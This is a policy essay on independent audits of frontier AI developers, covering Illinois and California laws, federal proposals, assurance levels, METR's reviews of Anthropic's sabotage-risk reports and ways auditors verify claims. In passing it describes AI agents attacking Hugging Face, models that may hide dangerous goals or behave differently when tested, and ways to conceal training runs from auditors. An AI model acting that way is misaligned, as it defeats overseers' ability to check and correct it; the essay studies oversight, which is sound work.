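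| Scheme | What it examines | Who examines it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | An accredited certifier | Three years, with yearly checks |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | An accredited auditor and outside testers | One year, with quarterly tests |
| EU conformity marking | A high-risk AI system | Usually the maker, sometimes a notified body | Until the maker substantially modifies the system; notified bodies' certificates also expire |

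### A compulsory audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement applies to developers that train frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. Models trained with less computing power are excluded however capable they are, so the law will cover fewer models if developers learn to get the same abilities from less training.

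Each such developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets the definition, whichever is later. The auditor must decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and whether its internal controls are adequate. The auditor's report must explain each deviation and recommend improvements.

The Act requires developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. To check compliance, the auditor will need test logs, release approvals and security records that outsiders can't see. The Act also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries, by default every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries matter because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models.

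The auditor must know about the safety of frontier models, be free of specified conflicts of interest, and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that phrase refers to a detailed rulebook, but none exists for frontier models. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for standards for independent evaluators. The first auditors in Illinois will largely have to decide for themselves how much work is enough. The developer also picks and pays its auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system.

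Illinois does better on publication. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, so it can't keep a bad result private. This is close to the rule that Bolton and colleagues wanted for credit ratings. A developer could still avoid publishing a harsh report if it can replace the auditor after seeing a draft. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies hold a trial audit before the law requires one. This would help honest developers find their faults early, but it would also show less honest ones which auditors are lenient.

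The two law firms describe the state's copy of the audit report differently. Cooley says the emergency management agency and the attorney general receive the report, while Levi and colleagues seem to say they receive the redacted version. The full report would be much more useful to an attorney general comparing the findings with the company's advertising. The firms also give different effective dates, 1 January 2027 (Levi and colleagues) and 1 January 2028 (Cooley), but agree on when the audits begin. Developers must file basic details about themselves from 1 January 2027.

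Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit is a violation. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. If a thorough audit costs more than $1 million, a developer could save money by skipping the first one, though it would be openly breaking the law and would face higher penalties for later violations.

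### California's register of auditors

California's two laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulate auditors and leave developers free not to hire one. AB 1405 creates a public register, run by the state's Government Operations Agency. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered" audit without being on it. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the law and its earlier drafts, gives the main duties of a registered auditor:

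- It may not audit a client if it has a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count as such an interest.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a control it designed for the client.
- It may not assign people who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for what it is auditing.
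- It must state in its report what it did not assess, including any gaps in the access it had.
- It must keep the evidence behind its results for at least ten years.

The report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final text bans individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor can apply for a job with the client as soon as that work ends.

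Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the law protects an auditor's employees who do so. The agency may then investigate. If it finds a violation, it may remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general, but it must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants answer to the state's accountancy board instead, and the law treats them as meeting its independence rules if they follow those of their own profession.

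The process starts with a complaint, and few outsiders will see enough of an audit to file one. Complaints are more likely to come from insiders, as they did at DWS. The state could use the ten years of stored evidence to recheck a random sample of audits, as in Gujarat, but AB 1405 doesn't require the agency to do this.

### Designated verifiers and the courts

SB 813 (text at CalMatters, 2026) adds a voluntary upper tier. An auditor can apply for designation as an "independent verification organisation" by showing that it can assess the risks of AI systems and choose suitable methods for doing so. The assessed company may pay the organisation market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The credit rating model has this rule and a second one, compulsory publication, which SB 813 lacks. Designated organisations report to the state each year on their methods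 and funding, but not on their findings.

The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These procedures must take account of failures to follow standards, material misrepresentations in applications or audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, conduct that casts doubt on an organisation's integrity or competence, and lapses in cybersecurity. Including cybersecurity is sensible because an auditor with deep access to an unreleased model is an obvious target for thieves.

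The legislature weakened SB 813 considerably before passing it. An early version would have had private bodies certify models and required them to decertify any that no longer met the bodies' requirements. According to a California Assembly analysis, a later draft would have had a state commission write both minimum and more demanding standards for assessing AI systems. One draft defined an audit as covering whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security, but under the final law an audit covers internal controls and processes, much like ISO/IEC 42001. California can remove an auditor from a list, but its new laws create no certificate for a model that anyone could withdraw.

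The drafts also differed on how a certificate would affect a lawsuit. In the earliest version, a developer sued over an injury could have used its certificate as an affirmative defence, which could defeat the claim even if the claimant's other allegations were true. The next version replaced this with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. The enacted law provides only that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

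The difference matters because, if certificates were as unreliable as the lax auditor's labels, an automatic defence would protect an undeserving developer about half the time. The final wording lets a court ask how thorough the audit was. Mondaq (2026) calls the phrase unclear and reads it as a possible mitigating factor for developers that commission audits. The phrase could also hurt them, since an audit that found a serious fault the company then ignored is surely relevant too.

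### The governor's order and the November recommendations

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom shortened the deadlines. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) sets these dates:

| Step | Date in the statute | Date in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for designating verification organisations | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Auditor register opens | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
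| Ban on unregistered audits | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

Summaries of the order disagree about the date for the register. Mondaq gives 1 May 2027 in one place and 1 December 2027 in another, and the order itself gives 1 December. Both of the order's new dates fall after Newsom leaves office in January 2027. The order would remain in force under his successor unless the successor changed it, in which case the statutory dates would apply again.

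The order also asked the agency to report by 16 November on stronger measures, including placing auditors inside the largest laboratories to verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers file. The agency met the deadline with a report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond". The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the report's main proposals two days later. The state would set baseline standards itself and require developers to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

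The proposals for auditors go well beyond the September laws. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026) reports that licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into tests, get sufficient access to the models and give regulators unredacted findings. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence or expertise. The report also recommends that California consider assigning auditors to developers, which would resemble the system that worked in Gujarat.

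The report's proposal to fund a public computing service with a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors might work against its other proposals. A 10 percent surcharge would add $200,000 to the cost of a thorough $2 million audit but only $20,000 to a superficial $200,000 one. A levy on revenue would raise the same money without making thorough audits more expensive.

None of this is law. Wiblin (2026) notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on 7 December and that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through. Wiblin thinks a court challenge is a bigger threat to the plan than a federal law overriding it.

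### Federal proposals

The US federal government does not require audits of AI developers. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for assessing the hacking abilities of advanced models. Under its text, the order cannot be used to create any mandatory licensing or approval (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). A second order and an industry accord followed in September, and the vice president spoke of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

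Members of Congress have made three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | How it differs | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Bill in the House, with some Republican support |
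| MONITOR Act | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model | Senate proposal |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside AI companies; the government can require limits on how fast abilities grow | Discussion draft |

An approval rule would have the most direct effect on safety claims, because officials would examine the evidence before customers saw the claim. Putting government evaluators inside the companies would remove the auditor's fee as a source of bias, but it would also make checking depend on budgets and on who is president. Energy Star's recent history illustrates that risk. The FRONTIER Act seems the most likely to advance. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote on it in September. Without binding standards, though, the act's evaluators would have more trouble concluding that a developer had failed.

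### The dispute over audits

The most common objection is that there aren't enough competent auditors. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues warn in their guidelines that a proper evaluation needs experts in fields from cybersecurity to mental health, and should examine the company's internal incentives as well as its technology. The number of auditors needed under the Illinois law may be manageable. If six developers each needed a team of 15 for three months a year, they would need about 23 full-time auditors in total. Continuous oversight, which California's report recommends, would need 90 if the same teams worked all year. Many people with the right skills presumably work for the developers.

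A long ban on auditing a former employer keeps auditors independent but shrinks an already small pool, and AB 1405's 12-month ban is a compromise. The desire for repeat business probably puts more pressure on auditors than past employment does. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). At a state senate hearing, a METR staff member also described "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

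Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to bond ratings before 2008 and wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool. Anthropic has endorsed that idea. The September letter from researchers asks only that developers choose evaluators with full editorial control, admit several groups, and give them the same access as their own safety staff. Admitting several groups is a good idea only if all of them publish.

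An audit against a company's own rules doesn't test whether those rules are adequate. A developer could comply perfectly with a framework that Stelling and colleagues would score at 18 percent, their median. The Illinois law partly addresses this by listing what a framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous abilities and the protection of model weights, but the developer still chooses the thresholds. California's proposed state standards would solve this problem if the state can write good ones. SB 813's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies, who know the subject best but also have the most to gain from easy standards.

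O'Shaughnessy argues that companies tend to do the minimum when a law requires an assessment, and that assessors then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries more about voluntary testing done for show, and thinks strong legal requirements would prevent it. Both are probably right about different companies, because a law can get a developer that does nothing to do the minimum but may do little for one that already invites harsh critics in. Siegel-Singh proposes that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the work, which would help in both cases.

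Supporters of audits object to developers assessing themselves. When Newsom signed the laws, Bauer-Kahan said industry can't "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, 2026). Leaders of the main AI companies committed to independent evaluations after this year's attacks by AI agents, and Anthropic said it was encouraged that the November report moved the discussion forward. Akerlof's argument implies that careful developers also have a commercial reason to want credible audits. Cooley adds that audits can reassure regulators and investors, but warns clients that a report may also become a "roadmap" for investigators. Much of an audit's value to people outside the company comes from its potential use in investigations.

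### No results before 2028

No frontier developer has yet been audited under these laws. The first published reports should come in 2028, under Illinois's law. Until then, the evidence consists of voluntary certificates, whose details stay private, and outside tests run on terms the developers agreed to.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to get a yearly independent bias audit of software that largely decides whom they hire or promote, and to publish a summary. Researchers who checked 391 employers reported in 2024 that only 18 had posted a summary. The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software plays a large enough part in the decision for the law to apply, and outsiders can't see how it decided. Illinois ties its audit requirement to computing power and revenue, which leaves much less room for that kind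 of judgement.

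## What auditors with inside access can verify

Several developers already let outside groups read unpublished documents and test unreleased models, ahead of the Illinois audits of 2028. How much these groups can verify depends on how long they have access, what they are allowed to see, and how often they must rely on the developer's own statements.

### Four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

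| Level | Time and access | Main checks | Can detect | Can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; queries to the model with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents | Auditors' own tests; interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
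| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; partial access to models' inner workings; logs, decision records, staff | Rerunning some of the developer's tests; comparing policy with practice | Negligence; cherry-picked results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in unsampled areas; secret systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; full access to models and records | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Collusion; tampered monitoring tools or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
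| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Proof from hardware and tamper-evident logs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year, and they considered AAL-4 infeasible.

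At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's formal statements at face value. At AAL-2, they use the company's documents to decide where to look, but base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. Auditors at either level would not reliably catch a developer that set out to deceive them.

The levels measure confidence in the audit, not the safety of the company. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible. Customers would probably misread an "AAL-3" badge as a safety grade, so auditors should never publish the level without the conclusion. The cost estimates can also help buyers spot inadequate audits, as audit prices did in Gujarat. If a firm offered an AAL-2 audit for $200,000, buyers should doubt that it would do the work.

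### Accurate audits that mislead

An audit can be right about everything it examined and still give a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it happens.

Developers run many models, including internal research versions, previews for partners and copies with different safeguards for particular customers. An auditor that examines only the best-behaved one may miss a much riskier one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on experimental OpenAI models, so an audit of the public ChatGPT would not have covered those models.

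A model can also become riskier without changing if the developer connects it to a new tool, loosens a filter, or starts sending some users' questions to a different model. An audit of the March settings may no longer apply in April.

A system can be more or less safe than the model inside it. A model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat may still contribute to harm inside agent software that links many small steps together. Strong controls can also keep risk low when a model has worrying abilities.

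A developer may guard its public service well but protect its stored models poorly. A thief who copied a model could run it without the safeguards the auditor had praised. At least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should assess the whole company. This is sensible but expensive, and most audits will have a narrower scope for some time. The claim "our model passed an independent audit" can then be true but misleading unless the auditor states what the audit left out. California will require registered auditors to do so.

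### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed public record of inside access comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. In its first review of this kind, METR (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared unredacted drafts, and both sides revised their documents during the review. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

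The next review took about three weeks in February and March 2026 and concerned a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), a small team read Anthropic's full report and a draft of its internal critique, and asked more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's report resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. It argues that sabotage risk is very low because of four supporting claims:

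- Anthropic's training methods are unlikely to give a model dangerous goals of its own.
- Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- The model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests.
- The model's limited abilities, together with Anthropic's monitoring, make ambitious harmful actions very difficult.

A safety case is easier to audit than a general assurance because an auditor can reject one step without rejecting the conclusion. METR graded each claim separately for its reasoning, the information behind it and whether METR agreed. It accepted the overall conclusion and the first, second and fourth claims, but was uncertain about the third. Its main reservation was that models may behave differently when tested, which limits any certificate based on tests.

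METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. An auditor working before release doesn't have that evidence, so it could draw only a weaker conclusion from the same documents.

Inside access also revealed mistakes. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to do harm unnoticed, which readers of the public report could not have known. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the others.

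### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's evidence about the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could be made into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had initially answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five, then reported that they had misunderstood the question or become more pessimistic on reflection. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, though it had no reason to believe the pressure was strong.

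Anthropic relied on the same survey in a separate report on the risk that AI will automate research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that one of the five participants had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. The statement that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold was therefore inaccurate, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it. The lowest probability on the form was "<50% chance", so employees who put the chance at 1 percent and at 45 percent would have ticked the same box.

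METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate to show it. METR relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Anthropic's claim was therefore probably true but unsupported. The scorecards could hardly have shown that the evidence was inadequate, because the fifth employee's answer came out only through correspondence with the company.

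Anthropic revised its sabotage report in response to METR, which then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published its reviews of both versions and recommends that readers use the review of the original (METR, 2026). This is a good practice for any auditor, because otherwise a developer could have its unsupported claims corrected in private and then present a clean review.

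### The August 2026 risk report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report with very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they call their review relatively lightweight. For the section on automated research, Anthropic also shared extensive unpublished data.

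According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's "July 15th models" was low, but the models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This matters for claims about conduct because a developer can say it followed its safety framework only if it correctly judged which thresholds its models had crossed.

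thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR estimated AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. The commentary adds that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included alongside public ones. An outside rater without access to the unreleased models could not have done this analysis.

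### Payment, deadlines and the right to publish

| Outside check | Who paid | Control over publication | Effect on the developer's claims or product |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's sabotage report, early 2026 | METR took no payment | Anthropic could veto or redact; METR reworded one point | Anthropic revised the report |
| METR on automated research, spring 2026 | METR took no payment | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither | METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result |
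| METR on misalignment, October 2026 | METR took no payment | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither | METR kept all its conclusions |
| METR on automated research, November 2026 | METR took no payment | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose that it had | METR disputed whether models had crossed a threshold |
| Reviewers of OpenAI's gpt-oss, 2025 | OpenAI offered payment | OpenAI approved what reviewers published | OpenAI changed parts of its test method |
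| UK and US government institutes, before release | Taxpayers | Terms mostly confidential | Developers fixed safety problems before release |

The government tests may do the most good, although outsiders learn the least from them. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have found safety issues that developers then dealt with before releasing their models. In some cases, developers also gave these bodies access to a model's reasoning and internal documents. When a developer fixes a fault before release, it avoids making a false claim that would later need to be withdrawn.

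An evaluator that refuses payment can still lack independence. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no money for these assessments but receives access to models and free use of them. That free use can be worth a lot. In March 2026, according to METR (2026), thieves stole a key that gave METR access to public models and in three weeks used about $600,000 in credits that the developer had provided free. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR has disclosed that such benefits give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, that it shares a building with some of their staff, and that some of its own staff have close personal relationships with the companies' employees.

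Consulting firms have more conventional conflicts of interest. Accenture will evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company, and each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt its AI tools. Financial auditors face strict limits on selling other services to the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues want the same limits for AI auditors, which would be hard to reconcile with Accenture's arrangement.

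Short deadlines may weaken the findings as much as conflicts of interest do. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four and cut the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that METR helped to write, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio disclosed all this because it follows AEF-1, so readers can at least give the result less weight. Disclosing the time allowed takes little effort, and regulators could easily require it whenever a developer advertises an outside test.

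No auditor seems to have announced a completed AAL-2 audit. METR's November assessment comes closest, because it took months and drew on extensive unpublished data. But it covered one kind of risk, and an AAL-2 audit would also examine company practices more broadly, such as how staff decide on releases. AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier auditing, plans pilot audits, as he explains in *The Launch of AVERI*.

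### Fixing the meaning of a claim

Suppose a developer announces, "We tested this model, found it gave no serious help with novel cyberattacks, and followed our release rules." An AAL-2 audit could check most of this claim, but the auditor would first have to get the developer to say exactly what it meant.

In a safety claim, "this model" could mean the bare model or the whole product, with its filters and tools. "Novel" could mean an attack on a software flaw that nobody has reported, or a small variation on a known attack. "Serious help" needs a point of comparison, and "our release rules" needs a date, because developers revise their rules. A checkable version might read: "Between 2 and 27 March, our staff gave version 4.1, with its safeguards off, 20 tasks that require finding and exploiting an unreported flaw. It completed none. The safety committee signed the release form that our rules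 of 10 January require." The auditor and the developer should agree on the wording before the auditor looks at the results, so that neither can adjust the meaning to fit them.

The precise version also makes it clearer how little the test shows. If the model fails all 20 tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as 14 percent (with 95 percent confidence). It would have to fail 100 out of 100 to bring that figure down to 3 percent. Even a low rate may be useful to an attacker who can keep trying, since a method that works in 5 percent of attempts has a 92 percent chance of working at least once in 50 attempts. "Found no serious help" is therefore too strong a summary of 20 failures.

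### Was the tested model the one customers got?

The auditor next has to confirm that the developer released the model it tested. This is fairly simple if the auditor has access to the model's file. A standard calculation turns any file into a short code, and changing a single number in the file changes the code. If the tested file and the file on the company's servers have the same code, they are the same model. The auditor would still have to check that the filters, tools and instructions used with the model were the same in testing and after release.

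An auditor without access to the servers can check whether customers are getting the tested model by using a statistical signature, which Brundage and colleagues include in AAL-2. In a simple version, the auditor finds a harmless question that the tested model answers with "yes" 70 percent of the time, then asks the public service this question 200 times from ordinary accounts. If customers are getting the same model, about 140 answers should be "yes", give or take 13. If the developer has substituted a model that answers "yes" 40 percent of the time, there will be only about 80.

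A partial substitution is much harder to detect. If the developer sends 5 percent of questions to the other model, the auditor should expect 137 "yes" answers instead of 140, a difference too small to notice. Detecting it reliably with this one question would take more than 8,000 queries, although using many questions would help. A signature can therefore show that most customers are getting the tested model, but not that all of them are.

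Secure hardware could provide stronger proof. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't look into, and can use a built-in key to sign a statement of exactly what they loaded. An auditor could compare that statement with the code of the tested file. This would prove what that chip loaded, provided the chip's maker is trustworthy and nobody has tampered with the chip. It would not cover other machines unless they all had to provide such statements.

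The same equipment can keep the model's file hidden from the auditor and the test questions hidden from the developer. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried this with OpenMined's PySyft software on Nvidia H100 chips. By January 2026 the trials had covered only small systems not in commercial use, so they don't show what the method would cost or how well it would work on a frontier model.

Cryptographic logs would help auditors detect changes to a developer's records. Each entry contains a code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry would alter every later code. If the auditor keeps a copy of the latest code, the developer can't quietly rewrite or backdate a test result. The log doesn't show whether an entry was true when written or whether staff recorded everything.

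Auditors could find some omissions by comparing a developer's available computing power with the use recorded in its logs. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its logs account for 68 million. If each chip does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour, the missing 4 million chip-hours could have been used for a secret training run of about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, about 6 percent of the 10²⁶ at which the Illinois law begins to apply. The auditor could rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ operations, but not a smaller one that removed the safeguards from an existing model.

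### Rerunning the tests and reading the records

The auditor should choose at random which tests to rerun. Suppose the developer ran 50 cybersecurity tests and misreported five. An auditor that reran ten would have a 69 percent chance of including at least one of the five, and rerunning 20 would raise that to 93 percent. A different result on one rerun proves little, because a model can answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor would have to repeat each test several times. It should also ask for the logs of every run, including unpublished ones, in case the developer ran the tests repeatedly and reported only the best result.

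Rerunning a weak test only confirms a weak result, so the auditor also has to judge how hard the testers tried. For example, it would check which tools they gave the model and whether they switched off the safeguards. Four days' work by generalists and two months' work by experienced hackers could both end in "found no serious help". At AAL-2, the auditor's own specialists would also test the model. If they got it to complete a task that it had failed in the developer's tests, the finding would be wrong, even if the developer had reported it honestly.

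To check the claim about release rules, the auditor would compare the approvals with the rules in force at the time. A sign-off dated after the launch would disprove the claim. Interviews matter too, because a form doesn't show whether anyone overruled an objection. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. METR has asked developers to allow such interviews in private.

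If a developer withholds records without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw a negative conclusion, as standards for financial auditors already provide. In this example, the auditor would report that it could not verify the claim about release rules because the developer had withheld the approvals.

### When a finding expires

A finding applies only to the model, settings and form of release that the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list these conditions and to lapse, or drop to a lower level, when one of them changes materially. Aviation already has a version of this rule. A company must apply to amend its approval if its changes take it outside the requirements. Experts have not agreed on how large a change in an AI system should count as material.

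A finding on the cybersecurity claim should end as soon as the developer updates the model, adds a tool or loosens a filter. It should also have a fixed end date, because attackers get better at using a model even if the developer changes nothing. METR published its view of Anthropic's July 15th models on 5 November, 16 weeks later. Under a three-month limit, that finding would have expired before it was published.

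After all these checks, the auditor might be able to write: "Version 4.1, with the settings customers had on 30 March, completed none of 20 tasks that require an unreported flaw. We reran ten of them and got the same result. Our four specialists also spent six weeks trying to get it to complete one and failed. We saw the release form, signed before launch. This finding expires on 30 September, or earlier if the model, its tools or its filters change." This is much less reassuring than "no serious help with novel cyberattacks", but customers can learn from it what the developer knows, and regulators have a definite claim to enforce.

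### Trade secrets and leaks

Developers object that auditors could leak information that would help competitors or criminals. METR's experience shows that this concern is reasonable. In May 2026, while hackers were probing its systems, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database that contained some sensitive output from AI models. An independent researcher found and reported the fault. METR believes that the hackers never exploited it and that no sensitive information leaked in this incident or in the March theft.

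METR takes precautions that are unusual for a research group. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers, and staff refer to the model by an animal codename even in private conversation (METR, 2026). Keeping the material at the developer is safer still, because the auditor then has no copy outside the company to lose. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now work at Anthropic, with company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see this team's work.

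These arrangements resolve most of the security objection, but they don't settle what the public may learn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its results. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. These terms are much better than the veto in the earlier reviews, but SecureBio, which has less access, still needs approval to publish. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

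Redaction has become a bigger problem as auditors have gained more access. Anthropic redacted five passages from its sabotage report in early 2026, and METR thought that publishing them would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk. In the November assessment, METR said that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions were redacted. Readers then have to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it, though this is better than having to trust Anthropic's. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator with the full text could at least check whether the redactions covered secrets or merely embarrassing information.

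Auditors who work inside a company may become reluctant to criticise it. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who have a desk and go to staff drinks become friends with the people they should criticise, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. A second team could provide some protection by rechecking a random sample of the first team's work from outside, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues require several independent teams only at AAL-4, but a few rechecks would be affordable much sooner.

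## Delisting by app stores, indexes and other intermediaries

A developer can leave a safety claim on its website even after an auditor finds that the claim is wrong. App stores, marketplaces, index providers and other intermediaries can't change the website, but they control lists and labels that customers use, and they can usually delist a product without a court order. Intermediaries in other industries have delisted companies for years, sometimes hundreds at once.

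### The steps of a removal

A fair and effective removal has seven steps, and it can go wrong at any of them.

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The intermediary publishes what listed companies must do and may not claim | The rule covers paperwork or content, but not whether claims are true |
| Finding | Somebody checks and records a breach | Nobody checks, or the checker relies on the company's own account |
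| Notice | The intermediary tells the company what is wrong and sets a deadline | Customers learn nothing in the meantime |
| Chance to answer | The company disputes the finding or fixes the fault | The company makes small changes to gain time |
| Removal | The intermediary removes the product or label | It needs the company's business and backs down |
| Publication | It announces who lost the listing, when and why | The entry simply disappears |
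| Route back | The company returns once it has proved a change | It returns on a promise, or can't return and so has no reason to improve |

Giving companies notice and a chance to answer protects them from mistaken findings, but a harmful product may stay on sale until the deadline for answering passes. In urgent cases, an intermediary can suspend the listing first and hear the company afterwards.

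### Removal for missing a deadline

The UN Global Compact is a voluntary scheme whose members pledge to respect ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Its *Integrity Measures Policy* requires a company to file a report each year between April and July. If the company doesn't, the Compact marks it "non-communicating" on its website. If it still hasn't filed by the end of December, the Compact delists it and publishes the reason. The company can rejoin by paying any outstanding fees, filing a report and sending a letter of recommitment.

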